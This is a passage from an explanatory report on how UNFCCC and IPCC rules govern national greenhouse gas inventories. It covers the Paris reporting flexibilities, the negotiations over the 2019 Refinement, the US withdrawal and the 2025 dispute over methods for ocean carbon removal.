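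By 7 December the gap had narrowed. A UNFCCC draft had every country using the 2006 Guidelines, but an exception, still in square brackets, would have let developing countries that needed flexibility use the Revised 1996 Guidelines with the 2000 and 2003 guidance instead. The first reports would be due in either 2022 or 2024, though developing countries might have until 2026, or as long as they liked.

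The final text, decision 18/CMA.1, does not include the exception. All parties had to submit their first report by 31 December 2024, though the least developed countries and small island states may submit the information at their discretion. If the final text had kept the exception, anyone comparing two countries' totals would have needed to know which decade's methods each country had used.

Developing countries seem to have received something in return. Under the draft, a country with enough capacity to follow a rule in full "shall do so". The final decision drops that sentence and lets each developing country decide for itself whether it needs flexibility. A country that uses this flexibility must name the rule, briefly explain what capacity it lacks, and give its own estimate of when it will improve. Reviewers may not question whether it lacks that capacity.

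### What flexibility allows

None of the flexibility in decision 18/CMA.1 concerns the choice of guidelines. A country that invokes it uses the same methods as everyone else but reports fewer things, less often or in less detail. The main provisions, as UNFCCC sets them out, are these:

| Subject | General rule | With flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| Key categories | The largest categories, up to 95% of the total | Up to 85% |
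| Gases | Seven gases or groups of gases | Three, plus any others in the country's pledge, in carbon trading or in its earlier reports |
| Years covered | Every year from 1990 | The reference year of the pledge, and every year from 2020 |
| Latest year | Two years before the report | Three years before |
| Uncertainty | Numerical estimates | A description for key categories, if data for numbers are lacking |
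| Categories small enough to leave out | Below 0.05% of national emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower | Below 0.1% or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower |

The last row has a rather odd effect on small countries, which can skip only very small categories. Suppose an island emits 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, excluding land use. Under the general rule, it can skip a category only if that category emits less than 200 tonnes, equivalent to the methane from about 119 cattle (at 60 kg of methane a head and a global warming potential of 28). With flexibility, the limit rises to 238 cattle. Under the general rule, a country that emits a billion tonnes can skip a category equivalent to nearly 300,000 cattle.

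The island and the large country are treated alike in proportion to the total. But finding out how many cattle an island has, and what they eat, takes someone's time whether or not the answer matters to the climate. UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports a similar complaint from a group of countries about the reporting tools. The group finds that the tools were designed with larger or higher-emitting countries in mind, and that adapting small-scale data to them adds work for teams already short of staff.

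### "Shall", "may" and "encouraged"

Under the Paris rules, every party "shall use" the 2006 Guidelines, "should make every effort" to use the recommended tiers, and "may use" compatible national methods. Developed countries had already accepted these levels of obligation at Durban.

Decision 18/CMA.1 also allows a country to stay at Tier 1, the simplest level of method, if it lacks the resources to do more. The country must document why it departed from the recommended method, and should put the category on its list for improvement. Because this applies to any party, a rich country could in principle claim a lack of resources, but it would have to do so publicly.

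The weakest grade is "encouraged", and the *2013 Wetlands Supplement* is an example. It adds methods for drained and rewetted peat soils and for coastal wetlands such as mangroves. The COP encouraged developed countries to use the supplement in the year it appeared. Five years later, at Katowice, the CMA encouraged all parties to the Paris Agreement to use it, but its use has never become compulsory.

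Suppose two countries let fish farmers dig up mangroves, releasing 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the soil in each country. One applies the supplement and reports the emissions. The other uses only the 2006 Guidelines and leaves them out. If the 2006 Guidelines contain no method for this source, both inventories count as complete under the reporting rules for developed countries, because those rules only require an inventory to cover sources for which the 2006 Guidelines give methods or the COP has agreed on supplementary ones. The country that applied the supplement then appears to emit 2 million tonnes more than the other, which gives countries little reason to apply it.

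One reason to leave such a method optional is that many countries have never mapped their peat and, if required to use the method, would have to leave gaps or guess. Leaving it optional also lets countries with good data try it and show whether it works. But an optional method makes totals harder to compare, and neither decision sets a date when the encouragement becomes a duty.

### Later versions

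The parties did provide for new editions in paragraph 20 of decision 18/CMA.1, under which each party "shall use any subsequent version or refinement of the IPCC guidelines agreed upon by" the CMA. Once the CMA agrees to an edition, every party must use it, and the reporting rules don't need to be rewritten.

The words "agreed upon by" mean that a new edition of the guidelines becomes compulsory only when the CMA agrees to it, rather than as soon as the IPCC accepts it. Until then, a country may go on using the 2006 text, and because the CMA decides by consensus, a few determined governments can block agreement. SBSTA has to carry out a first review of the reporting rules by 2028, but it need only update them "as appropriate".

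There is a case for this kind of veto. Governments accepted the duty to report without knowing what later editions would contain, and a new edition can change their totals, the cost of their inventories, and the list of sources they have to disclose. The drawback is that when governments disagree, the old method stays in place by default. Some countries can adopt better science sooner, since they may use national methods and factors consistent with the Guidelines, but only if they have the staff to justify them.

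### Do the Guidelines suit most countries?

Leehi Yona and colleagues argue in *Refining national greenhouse gas inventories* (2020) that the problems begin before negotiators receive any text. They say the IPCC's guidelines are not equipped to produce national inventories for most countries, and they want a faster process that makes better use of recent advances in combining scientific evidence.

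The 2006 livestock chapter sets a default of 31 kg of methane a year per animal for non-dairy cattle throughout Africa and the Middle East, where breeds, pastures and climates vary widely. A country without its own measurements has to use that figure, or find a better one and defend it. A country that used the 2006 defaults in a report filed in 2024 relied on numbers at least 18 years old.

The usual answer is that tiers exist to let a small office start with defaults and improve its largest categories first. The Paris Agreement also promises developing countries support for their reporting, which comes largely through the Global Environment Facility, a fund for environmental projects.

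The first reports suggest that this answer is about half right. By 5 June 2026, 91 developing countries had submitted one, so offices of very different sizes can use the Guidelines. Moving to higher tiers is harder. In the secretariat's 2026 synthesis, more than 20 countries describe problems with their inventories, such as lacking the technical capacity to apply higher tiers to key categories. Many depend on a handful of trained people, and on foreign consultants for tasks like compiling the inventory. When those people leave, their knowledge is lost, which was the enforcement branch's worry about Greece in 2008.

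More than 20 countries also object to how the support works. Money tends to arrive project by project, after long application procedures, so a team assembled for one report may have broken up before the next. Some of the complaints are about small problems that would be easy to fix. The IPCC's inventory software and the UNFCCC's reporting tools use different names for some categories and do not exchange data easily, and users struggle with frequent updates and with tools that require good English.

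Tiers therefore let a country report with poor data, but they do not improve the data. A country uses the default of 31 kg because it lacks feed surveys and measurements, and it would need those to check whether the figure is right for its cattle. Yona and colleagues seem right about accuracy, even if most countries can now produce some kind of inventory.

### Who reports in 2026

In June 2025 the UNFCCC secretariat counted 103 first reports, 67 of them from developing countries, according to Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62* (2025). A year later developing countries had filed 91, including 27 from the least developed countries and small island states. Adding the 36 that other parties had filed by June 2025 gives about 127 reports, from roughly two-thirds of the Agreement's 194 parties, a year and a half after the deadline.

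The synthesis does not break the reports down by the guidelines used. In principle a breakdown should be unnecessary, because decision 18/CMA.1 requires every country to use the 2006 Guidelines. However, a few countries say that their detailed data do not match the 2006 categories and that they will have to collect the data differently.

The second reports are due by 31 December 2026. By 20 May, at least 37 countries and the European Union had filed the inventory part, according to UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports*. Nearly all were developed countries with an annual April deadline. Greece, whose inventory arrived about seven months late in 2007, submitted on 6 April, ahead of all but three countries. On 8 August, Colombia became the first to send a complete second report, according to UN Climate Change's *Colombia becomes first country to submit its second Biennial Transparency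 Report* (2026). It had improved some of its methods since its first report.

Governments appear to read each other's reports. At Bonn in June 2026, a record 37 countries presented theirs and received 148 questions from 25 parties, according to UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). About half the questions were about climate policies and pledges.

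### The United States leaves

The duty applies to every party, but not quite every country is a party. Iran, Libya, Yemen and the United States are not on the UNFCCC's list of parties that owe a second report.

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after giving notice, as recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). On 7 January, President Trump and the State Department had already announced that the country would withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the UNFCCC and the IPCC, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* points out that the United States was the first industrialised nation to ratify the UNFCCC and is the only country ever to announce that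 it wants to leave.

The United States remained a party to the Convention after the announcement, because a party that wants to leave has to notify the United Nations and then wait a year. The US government gave notice on 27 February 2026, and its withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Until then, decision 24/CP.19 still requires the country to submit an annual inventory made with the 2006 Guidelines, although it no longer has to report under the Paris Agreement. A later government that wanted to return to the Paris Agreement would first have to rejoin the Convention, since only parties to the Convention can join the Agreement.

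Leaving the IPCC is less clear-cut, because the Panel has no founding treaty with an exit clause. Table.Media's *This is what the withdrawal from the UNFCCC and IPCC means* (2026) called the legal details unclear and the setback for funding and science huge. American scientists can still write methodology reports, because observer organisations may nominate authors and the bureau may add experts itself, but they may find it harder to get their time and travel paid for. A government that stays away from the plenary has no say in the outline or acceptance of the next report.

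The other parties' duties do not change, because neither the 2013 decision nor the 2018 decision depends on American participation. But those parties will have one fewer large emitter's inventory to compare with their own, and neither treaty gives them a way to make the United States report.

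## The 2019 Refinement: governments dispute a scientific text

The *2019 Refinement to the 2006 IPCC Guidelines* is the IPCC's latest general update of its inventory methods. No treaty requires any country to use it. More than 280 experts worked on it for over two years. When governments met in Kyoto in May 2019 to accept it, some asked for changes to chapters that the IPCC's procedures leave to the authors, and they got several of those changes.

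### What the Refinement changed

In 2014 the IPCC's inventory bureau concluded that the 2006 Guidelines were technically sound and needed no fundamental revision, though parts might need refining. The Task Force looked for those parts through an online survey and four expert meetings. The final draft of the overview chapter, which the IPCC prepared for the Kyoto session, lists the criteria for choosing what to refine. A source that matters to only a few countries might not qualify. The new science also had to be mature enough to support a method or a default factor, and countries had to be able to collect the data.

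The Refinement therefore leaves much of the 2006 text unchanged, including the tiers, the definition of good practice and the managed land proxy. In the energy volume, it changes only the methods for *fugitive emissions*, the gas that escapes from mines, wells and processing plants. It adds factors for unconventional oil and gas exploration and for abandoned wells. Elsewhere it adds industrial sources, such as hydrogen production, and revises many factors for soils, livestock and waste. Compilers need both documents, and a table in each volume shows which one to use for each section. Merging the two would take a new decision by the Panel.

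Some of the new defaults are very different from the old ones. For example, soil microbes turn part of the nitrogen on farmland into nitrous oxide, which causes 265 times as much warming over 100 years as the same mass of carbon dioxide. The 2006 Guidelines used the same percentages for this conversion in every climate, but the Refinement also gives separate values for wet and dry climates.

*Default share of nitrogen that leaves the soil directly as nitrous oxide*

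| Source of nitrogen | 2006 Guidelines | Refinement, wet climate | Refinement, dry climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic fertiliser | 1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Manure spread on fields, crop residues | 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Dung and urine of grazing cattle | 2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Suppose a country's farmers spread synthetic fertiliser containing 100,000 tonnes of nitrogen. The 2006 factor gives these emissions, where 44/28 converts a mass of nitrogen into a mass of nitrous oxide:

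100,000 × 0.01 × 44/28 × 265 = 416,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent

The Refinement's factors give 666,000 tonnes if all the fields are in a wet climate and 208,000 tonnes if they are all in a dry one.

The Refinement also raises the default for non-dairy cattle in Africa from 31 to 52 kg of methane per animal per year. For the hypothetical herd of 2 million, this raises estimated annual emissions from 62,000 to 104,000 tonnes of methane. Before the Kyoto session, a government with good statisticians could estimate how the new text would change its national total.

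### Main text or appendix

IPCC methodology reports can put a method in an appendix, as a basis for future work, when their authors think it is not mature enough to serve as full guidance. The 2006 Guidelines put parts of their reservoir guidance in an appendix. By 2019 the authors thought the science had advanced enough to move those methods into the main text. Methods for harvested wood had moved the same way between 2003 and 2006.

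As in the Kyoto reviews, a compiler can usually leave out a source whose method appears only in an appendix. A government that would rather not report a source therefore has a reason to call its method immature, whether or not it is.

In Kyoto, delegates proposed putting parts of the guidance on biochar, flooded land, natural disturbances, and oil and gas in appendices. Only the biochar method ended up in one. Some material on coal exploration moved from an appendix to the main text.

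### Who should mention the cost?

The session ran from 8 to 12 May, with more than 380 participants from over 125 countries. Their formal task was to adopt the overview chapter and accept the rest. Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental negotiations, covered the session in *49th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC-49)* (2019).

India first questioned whether developing countries could feasibly use the Refinement. Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, asked for the introduction to mention that countries might need money and training to apply it. New Zealand objected, with support from the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and Switzerland. They said that this statement was outside the Refinement's scope, that the Panel did not yet know whether it was true, and that the text was meant for inventory compilers, not policymakers. Norway also wanted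 to keep the IPCC's work separate from the UNFCCC's.

Eduardo Calvo, one of the Task Force's two co-chairs, suggested a sentence saying only that the authors had not assessed these implications, but the delegates could not agree on that either, so they put both positions in the session report. The authors made no concessions, and neither the overview nor the underlying chapters mentioned the cost.

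Thelma Krug, an IPCC vice-chair, told a press conference that developing countries most needed data and knowledge, rather than help using the Guidelines. That fits the complaints in the first Paris reports, but using the Refinement still takes work. For example, to use the new fertiliser factors, a compiler has to find out how much nitrogen farmers spread in each climate zone for every year back to 1990.

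### Biochar

*Biochar* is a kind of charcoal made by heating plant material with little oxygen. Farmers can add it to soil, where part of its carbon may stay for centuries. The draft gave compilers a Tier 1 method for counting this carbon, using default values for the fraction that remains after a hundred years. If farmers add biochar containing 700,000 tonnes of carbon and 80% of it remains after a century, they have stored the equivalent of 2.05 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If only half remains, they have stored 1.28 million.

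Germany doubted that a Tier 1 method could estimate this long-term stability, because soils vary so much, and wanted countries to verify the storage periodically. India said the effect of biochar on mineral soils was still uncertain. The lead author replied that the method covered only biochar made under specified conditions and added to mineral soils on cropland or grassland.

One co-chair first agreed to delete the default values for biochar made at an uncontrolled or unspecified temperature. After informal consultations, he announced that the authors would move the whole Tier 1 method to an appendix. Kiyoto Tanabe, the other co-chair, said this would not affect the overview, but on Friday the delegates removed its reference to a refined "default" method, leaving only Tier 2 and Tier 3 methods. A country without its own measurements therefore has no method in the main text for claiming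 carbon removal from biochar.

### Flooded land and fires

Reservoirs emit carbon dioxide and methane as flooded soil and plants decay, but some of the land may have been emitting gas before the dam was built. The draft included a way to subtract those earlier emissions. For example, if a valley emitted the equivalent of 300,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year before the dam and a million tonnes after it, the subtraction would leave 700,000 tonnes.

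Russia, the United States, France, Italy and Finland objected because the Guidelines did not allow such subtraction for other kinds of land. The United States argued that emissions that "would have occurred otherwise" were hypothetical and did not belong in a report. The lead author said he understood the concern but had followed his instructions. Governments had asked for this kind of factoring out in the outline they adopted at Bangkok in 2016. The IPCC had declined to attempt it for forests in 2003.

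Sergei Semenov, a vice-chair of an IPCC scientific working group, replied that a scientific organisation could not put a bureaucratic error ahead of a scientific matter. Norway wanted the delegates to trust the authors, and Brazil warned against setting a precedent for changing a mandate.

Under the compromise, countries estimate total emissions using the managed land proxy and may add "indicative estimates of the anthropogenic component". A country with the reservoir above would report a million tonnes and could also show the 700,000.

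Governments had a similar dispute over natural disturbances. The draft gave countries a way to separate emissions caused by events such as wildfires from other emissions on managed land. Canada and Australia, which have large natural disturbances, called this a significant improvement that would help policymakers see what was driving their emissions. Russia thought the separation was extremely difficult, if not impossible. The United States worried that each country would define natural disturbances in its own way and so create loopholes.

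The lead author said the method was voluntary and only for estimating emissions, while the treaty's parties would decide how to count them towards targets. Russia replied that estimating and accounting could not be separated, because accounting depends on what countries report. This was a fair point, since a government that has published a lower "human" figure may be tempted to use it when it accounts for its Paris pledge.

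The United States, Russia and Finland suggested moving the section to an appendix, and the author was willing to consider it, but a contact group, a smaller meeting of interested delegates, kept the section in the main text. The group clarified that countries still had to report their national totals, and it presented the method as an additional reporting option, not a more advanced one.

According to the Bulletin, the authors changed the underlying chapters as well as the overview in both disputes. Riitta Pipatti of Finland and Rob Sturgiss of Australia reported the two compromises to the plenary. The IPCC draft lists both among the overview's authors, so some of the people negotiating the wording had helped to write it.

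### Oil, gas and coal

Saudi Arabia raised its main objection on Saturday afternoon, after the delegates had reviewed the whole energy section. With support from Iran and Algeria, it said the Refinement treated oil and gas exploration differently from coal exploration, even though coal emitted much more. Oil and gas had full methods in the main text, while the methods for coal exploration were partly in an appendix.

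One author answered that the main text covered only energy sources with public data from a range of production types, and that poorly understood sources went into an appendix, as in 2006. Another said differences in depth also mattered, because coal exploration has no gas blowouts that researchers can use to measure emissions. Saudi Arabia replied that the scientific sources for oil and gas had low confidence levels, and asked to move those sections to an appendix too.

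Norway urged the delegates to respect the authors' judgement, with support from the United States, the United Kingdom, China and others. The Saudi delegate pointed out that delegates had changed other parts of the report despite their respect for the authors.

By Sunday afternoon the authors had moved some of the coal material into the main text, including an equation for calculating emissions from exploration. They refused to move any of the oil and gas section. Saudi Arabia, now supported by Iraq, Syria and Egypt, still objected and complained of bias. Tanzania, supported by Togo and South Africa, asked for more time to find a compromise, while New Zealand warned that too few delegates might be left late in the evening to take a decision. Further consultations failed. Calvo told the delegates that the underlying report could not be negotiated.

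The coal concession is hard to reconcile with the authors' explanation that poorly understood sources belonged in an appendix. After they moved the equation out of the appendix, one of them told the plenary that there was so little literature on coal exploration that its emission factors were based only on expert opinion. By the authors' standard, the equation should have stayed in the appendix. They seem to have moved it in the hope of ending the dispute, but the dispute continued.

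### Proceeding without consensus

When the Panel cannot reach consensus, *Principle 10(b)* of the principles governing IPCC work allows it to finish a report while recording the disagreement. Calvo said that differing views on scientific, technical or socio-economic matters can go into the document concerned, and those on policy or procedure into the report of the session. He invited the objecting countries to submit their views in writing.

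Saudi Arabia at first resisted using the principle, saying its objection was scientific. Calvo's explanation suggested that a scientific objection belonged in the document itself. But opponents of stronger wording in the decision said the specific objections would go into the meeting report, where fewer inventory compilers would see them.

Saudi Arabia agreed to go ahead if the Panel recorded its objection, but governments then argued over the wording of the decision. Saudi Arabia wanted the text to mention its objection explicitly. Switzerland and Germany feared that readers would think the whole Refinement lacked consensus, when the dispute concerned one issue. Ko Barrett, an IPCC vice-chair, suggested quoting Principle 10(b) in a footnote. Germany wanted footnotes for the other principles cited in the decision too, and warned about the precedent, but gave way because it was late.

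The Panel adopted the overview and accepted the underlying report on Sunday night, more than five hours after the session was due to end, with the oil and gas methods still in the main text. The same group of countries could delay the decision and have their disagreement recorded, but they could not block it as they could have in a treaty body.

### Was the report negotiable?

*What happened to each request*

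| Subject | Who pressed for a change | What the authors conceded | Overview | Underlying report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to developing countries | Saudi Arabia, Egypt, India | Nothing; both views went into the session report | No mention added | No mention added |
| Biochar | Germany, France, India | Moved the Tier 1 method to an appendix | Changed | Changed |
| Flooded land | Russia, United States, France, Italy, Finland | Made the separate human-caused estimate optional and indicative | Changed | Changed |
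| Natural disturbances | Russia, United States, Finland | Made it an additional option beside national totals | Changed | Changed |
| Oil, gas and coal | Saudi Arabia, Iran, Algeria, Iraq, Syria, Egypt | Moved some coal material to the main text | No change reported | Changed for coal only |

Calvo's claim is wrong about what happened that week, since the underlying report changed in four of the five cases. It is closer to the truth about who has the final say over the text. Earth Negotiations Bulletin notes that the authors agreed to every change and remained responsible for the text. They also refused the request that several governments pressed hardest, although accepting it would have let the meeting end on time.

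It is less clear why some requests succeeded. Germany and Saudi Arabia each argued that the evidence for a method was too weak and asked the authors to give that method less weight. The authors accepted the request about biochar and rejected the one about oil and gas. They may have had better data on gas wells than on how long charcoal lasts in soil. But the successful requests came from larger or more varied groups of countries, while the failed one came from a group that included several major oil exporters, which had an obvious interest in the result. Both explanations fit what happened, so the session does not show how firmly the authors would have resisted a united group of large countries.

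How governments agreed on these changes is also harder to check than the earlier reviews. Anyone can read authors' written replies to governments in the IPCC's *2019 Refinement Drafts and Review Comments*. But much of the bargaining in Kyoto took place in informal consultations, and the Bulletin mostly gives only their results.

There is a decent argument for allowing such changes, because governments have to use these methods and their delegates include experienced compilers who may spot an inconsistency that the authors missed. The objection to subtracting a reservoir's earlier emissions was a serious one, whoever made it. But governments can raise technical changes during the written reviews, when specialists have weeks to consider them and authors are freer to say no than when they are answering 125 delegations on a Sunday evening.

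### From Kyoto to the treaty

Some participants in Kyoto feared that the objectors would use the lack of consensus to slow the Refinement in the UNFCCC. Later events are only weak evidence that they were right.

In Madrid in December 2019, SBSTA could not agree on revising the inventory guidelines for developed countries and put the item on the agenda of its next session. The UNFCCC report does not mention the Refinement under that item. That week SBSTA also failed to agree on how to weight different gases, on fuel for international transport and on the tables for the Paris reports, so the disagreements extended well beyond one methodology report.

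The pandemic then delayed the negotiations, and the parties returned to the Paris reporting tables at Glasgow in November 2021. A late draft, UNFCCC's *Methodological issues relating to the enhanced transparency framework for action and support* (2021), already contained a sentence on the Refinement. Other paragraphs still had competing options and square brackets because negotiators had not agreed on them. The sentence on the Refinement had neither, and it went into the final decision unchanged.

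That decision, 5/CMA.3, is in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2022). Paragraph 28 of the decision only "Notes that Parties may use on a voluntary basis" the 2019 Refinement, which it cites by its full title.

This wording is weaker than that for the Wetlands Supplement, which the parties "encouraged" countries to use. It also does not trigger the 2018 rule on later editions, because that rule makes an edition mandatory once the CMA has agreed upon it, and use of the Refinement is voluntary.

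The Paris rules make only the 2006 Guidelines compulsory, but this is easy to miss. C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), a discussion paper from an American climate think tank, says that countries must use the 2006 Guidelines "or its subsequent refinements", which could suggest that a country may treat either edition as the standard.

Even without the Glasgow decision, a compiler could probably have used some of the Refinement's factors as national methods compatible with the 2006 Guidelines. The decision makes this easier to defend in a review, but it does not specify whether a country that volunteers to use the Refinement must adopt all of it or may choose individual factors. A country with dry farmland would lower its reported emissions by using the new fertiliser factor, while an African country with the hypothetical herd would raise its methane estimate by two-thirds.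 If each country uses only the factors it likes, their totals will be harder to compare.

In June 2022, an informal note published by the UNFCCC (2022) still listed competing options for developed countries' inventory rules under the Convention. That November, at Sharm el-Sheikh, the COP settled the rules for inventories submitted from 2024 onward. The UNFCCC's advance text cites the Glasgow decision in its preamble. The environmental law database ECOLEX lists the Sharm el-Sheikh decision as active, with the number 6/CP.27, in its entry *Revision of the UNFCCC reporting guidelines on annual inventories* (2022).

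None of these texts names a government that wanted compulsory use or one that prevented it. Opposition may have extended beyond the countries that objected in Kyoto, because others had doubts about the cost, and compulsory use would have required many countries to recalculate their inventories just as they were preparing their first Paris reports. The Glasgow decision also contains no request for the secretariat to list the countries that use the Refinement, so finding them requires checking the methods in each inventory. The United States, which had objected to part of the flooded-land text, began using the Refinement's methods for reservoirs in the inventory it published in 2022.

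As of October 2026, use of the Refinement is still voluntary, and SBSTA's November agenda has no item that would change this. The next scheduled opportunity to change it is the first review of the Paris reporting rules, due by 2028. C2ES suggests that the parties set a starting date for the review at COP31 this November. Its list of subjects for the review includes finance, adaptation and carbon markets, but not the choice of inventory guidelines. If the parties cannot agree on an update by 2028, the present rules stay in force, and countries can keep using the 2006 factors.

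## Ocean carbon removal: a fight over what may be measured

The IPCC's next dispute of this kind was over whether a report on carbon removal, due in 2027, should include ocean-based methods. Governments spent two sessions arguing about this in 2025. The dispute began before the report had any authors, whereas the 2019 Refinement was already finished when governments disputed it, and its authors were present to defend it.

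The Panel ordered the report in January 2024. It will supplement the 2006 Guidelines and cover machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air, products made from captured carbon dioxide, and crushed rock that farmers spread on fields to absorb carbon dioxide (*enhanced weathering*). The report will also cover biochar. Governments had the default method for biochar moved to an appendix in 2019, but experts now think they can provide default values, partly by building on that appendix.

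The report will also update the methods for carbon dioxide captured from chimneys, which the IPCC treats differently from removals. Capturing carbon dioxide from a power station prevents an emission, whereas a *removal* has to take it out of the atmosphere. This distinction causes problems for ocean methods, because the equipment acts on the seawater, which then has to absorb carbon dioxide from the air.

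### How the sea could take up more carbon

Surface water and air constantly exchange carbon dioxide. If the water holds less than it would in balance with the air above it, it absorbs more. Engineers have two main ways to create this shortage.

In *direct ocean capture*, a plant extracts carbon dioxide from seawater, sends it to storage or use, and returns the water to the sea. In *alkalinity enhancement*, an operator adds an alkaline substance, such as magnesium hydroxide, which turns dissolved carbon dioxide into bicarbonate:

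Mg(OH)2 + 2 CO2 → Mg²⁺ + 2 HCO3⁻

Unlike carbon dioxide, bicarbonate does not escape into the air, and it can stay dissolved for thousands of years. By this equation, a tonne of magnesium hydroxide binds about 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, though it binds less in real seawater.

An operator can weigh the magnesium hydroxide or meter the gas a plant extracts. The removal happens later, as the treated water spreads out and absorbs carbon dioxide over months or longer. Some of the water may sink before it has finished absorbing the gas.

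*Illustration: an invented plant that extracts and stores 100,000 tonnes of CO2 from seawater*

| Share of the extracted CO2 that the water replaces from the air | Removal from the atmosphere |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95,000 tonnes |
| 60% | 60,000 tonnes |

The plant's meter reads 100,000 tonnes in both cases. Finding out which row is right requires modelling the currents and the exchange of gas between air and sea, because the extra uptake is too thinly spread to measure directly. It is also unclear which country should count the removal, because an inventory covers a country's territory and the offshore areas under its jurisdiction, and treated water can drift out of both before it has absorbed all the extra CO2.

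### What the experts recommended

The IPCC's inventory Task Force gathered specialists in Vienna in July 2024. They started from a list of removal technologies in the Sixth Assessment Report and added direct ocean capture. According to the meeting record, IPCC (2024), they put both ocean methods forward for further work but not *ocean fertilisation*, which means feeding plankton so they take up carbon. They also proposed six criteria for choosing what the report should cover.

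In October, 78 experts applied these criteria at a scoping meeting in Copenhagen. They asked whether the existing Guidelines had a gap, whether a country could draw a boundary around the activity, and whether the activity was or would become significant. They also asked whether authors could supply Tier 1 default values, whether more detailed methods were feasible, and whether anyone could verify the results. The table draws on the Copenhagen record, also published as IPCC (2024), and on the outline that governments later adopted.

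| Technology | Tier 1 defaults | Higher-tier methods | Verification | In the final outline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct air capture | Difficult | More feasible | Needs standard monitoring plans | Yes |
| Enhanced weathering on land | Perhaps too little information | Feasible | By measuring carbon in soil and water | Yes |
| Direct ocean capture | Unlikely to be feasible | Feasible | More information needed | Only for water already processed by facilities |
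| Alkalinity enhancement | More information needed | Feasible | More information needed | No |
| Ocean fertilisation | No activity data | More information needed | More information needed | No; the experts left it out |

The experts recommended that a new Volume 7 include separate chapters on direct ocean capture and alkalinity enhancement. They evidently did not treat the criteria as requirements, since they also recommended including direct air capture, although they doubted it could have a simple default method. A report can provide higher-tier methods without a default when there is too little evidence for one, as the 2019 Refinement does for biochar.

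The Task Force's co-chairs, Takeshi Enoki and Mazhar Hayat, wrote in their foreword that the report would make "no judgement about the desirability or otherwise" of the technologies. They left questions of environmental, legal and social impact to the working groups that write the IPCC's scientific assessments.

### Hangzhou: was the sea ready?

Governments considered the outline in Hangzhou in February 2025, at the first session in the Panel's history that the United States did not attend. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *62nd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-62)* (2025) lists India, France, Belgium, Switzerland, Sweden, Norway, Germany, Chile and Türkiye among those that objected to Volume 7 on the first day. They called the technologies immature and their effects poorly understood, and some wanted the working groups to assess them before anyone wrote a method. Saudi Arabia wanted to keep the volume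 and include every technology.

Enoki replied that direct removal from waterbodies had been found to meet all six criteria. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group attending as an observer, said the scoping experts had thought it impossible to develop measurable, reportable and verifiable methods for open water. If so, the Task Force could not meet its own requirement for robust methods.

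The Copenhagen record does not fully support either statement. The experts saw a gap in the Guidelines on direct ocean capture and thought the activity could be significant, but they doubted that a default was feasible and did not yet know whether verification was. The activity therefore fits the six criteria rather weakly. But the IPCC recorded only that the experts needed more information, not that methods for open water were impossible. Some participants may have expressed stronger views in discussion than the record shows. The co-chairs and their support unit wrote it, though participants reviewed it.

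By Thursday the remaining objections were to carbon removal in open water. France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Azerbaijan, Canada and Australia opposed including it, and opponents cited risks to biodiversity, food security and human health. Saudi Arabia answered that neither feasibility nor environmental effects should matter in a methodology report. Saudi Arabia and Singapore supported methods for both open water and closed systems such as desalination and wastewater plants.

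On Friday the delegates had two options. The first was to move capture in closed systems to Volume 6, on carbon capture and storage, and drop the rest. The second was to keep Volume 7, with a footnote stating that the guidance did not prejudge the effects on marine ecosystems. Belgium, France and Germany could accept the first with more work on a footnote about risks, which Belgium called "already an enormous stretch". Saudi Arabia and Algeria wanted the second without conditions.

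The Netherlands then proposed waiting until governments had reviewed the first drafts of the next scientific assessments, which would contain the environmental evidence the Task Force had no mandate to collect. Saudi Arabia called this a "worrying precedent". María José Sanz of Spain, who was leading the talks, suggested keeping Volume 7 but putting alkalinity enhancement in an appendix. France, Austria and Germany refused, and the Panel postponed the question. The session closed more than 30 hours late, after many of the smallest delegations had gone home.

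Biochar shows why an appendix was worth refusing, since it gives the next group of authors a text to start from.

### Does measuring a technology endorse it?

There is a good argument for Saudi Arabia's position. The IPCC publishes methods for coal mines and landfills, and nobody takes this as approval of either. If operators are going to treat seawater anyway, a common method is better than a different one for each company or country. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *63rd Session of the IPCC (IPCC-63)* (2025) reports that supporters made this case again at the next session in Lima, arguing that the IPCC should be "technology neutral" and should not let fragmented and unverified approaches spread.

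The comparison with coal is imperfect, though, because a method for coal mines adds emissions to a country's total, while a method for ocean removal subtracts from it. Pollution goes unreported when a coal method is missing. But if a removal method is published too early and overstates the removal, a country can claim credit for carbon that is still in the air, and may then cut its other emissions by less. Governments therefore have some reason to ask for stronger evidence before accepting a removal method.

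The opponents also feared the effect of publishing a method. Belgium said after the settlement that including marine removal would have sent "the wrong signal". Saudi Arabia rejected this kind of reasoning, but in Hangzhou it had stressed the importance of deploying removal technologies to balance emissions that are hard to cut. It had also warned that more complex accounting could hinder those technologies. Both sides thus expected the method to influence how widely the technology spread. Saudi Arabia also exports a lot of oil, and credited removals would allow emissions from it to continue.

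The dispute did not divide rich countries from poor ones. In Hangzhou, India opposed the separate volume, though it sided with Saudi Arabia on much else. Palau and Antigua and Barbuda, two island states with much to lose from damage to the sea, joined the European objectors in Lima.

### The settlement in Lima

The Panel settled the outline on 30 October 2025. Under the decision (IPCC 2025), the report will have an overview chapter and six volumes. The outline leaves out Volume 7 except for one part, now Chapter 7 of Volume 6, which covers removal by capturing carbon dioxide from "water already processed by inland and coastal facilities".

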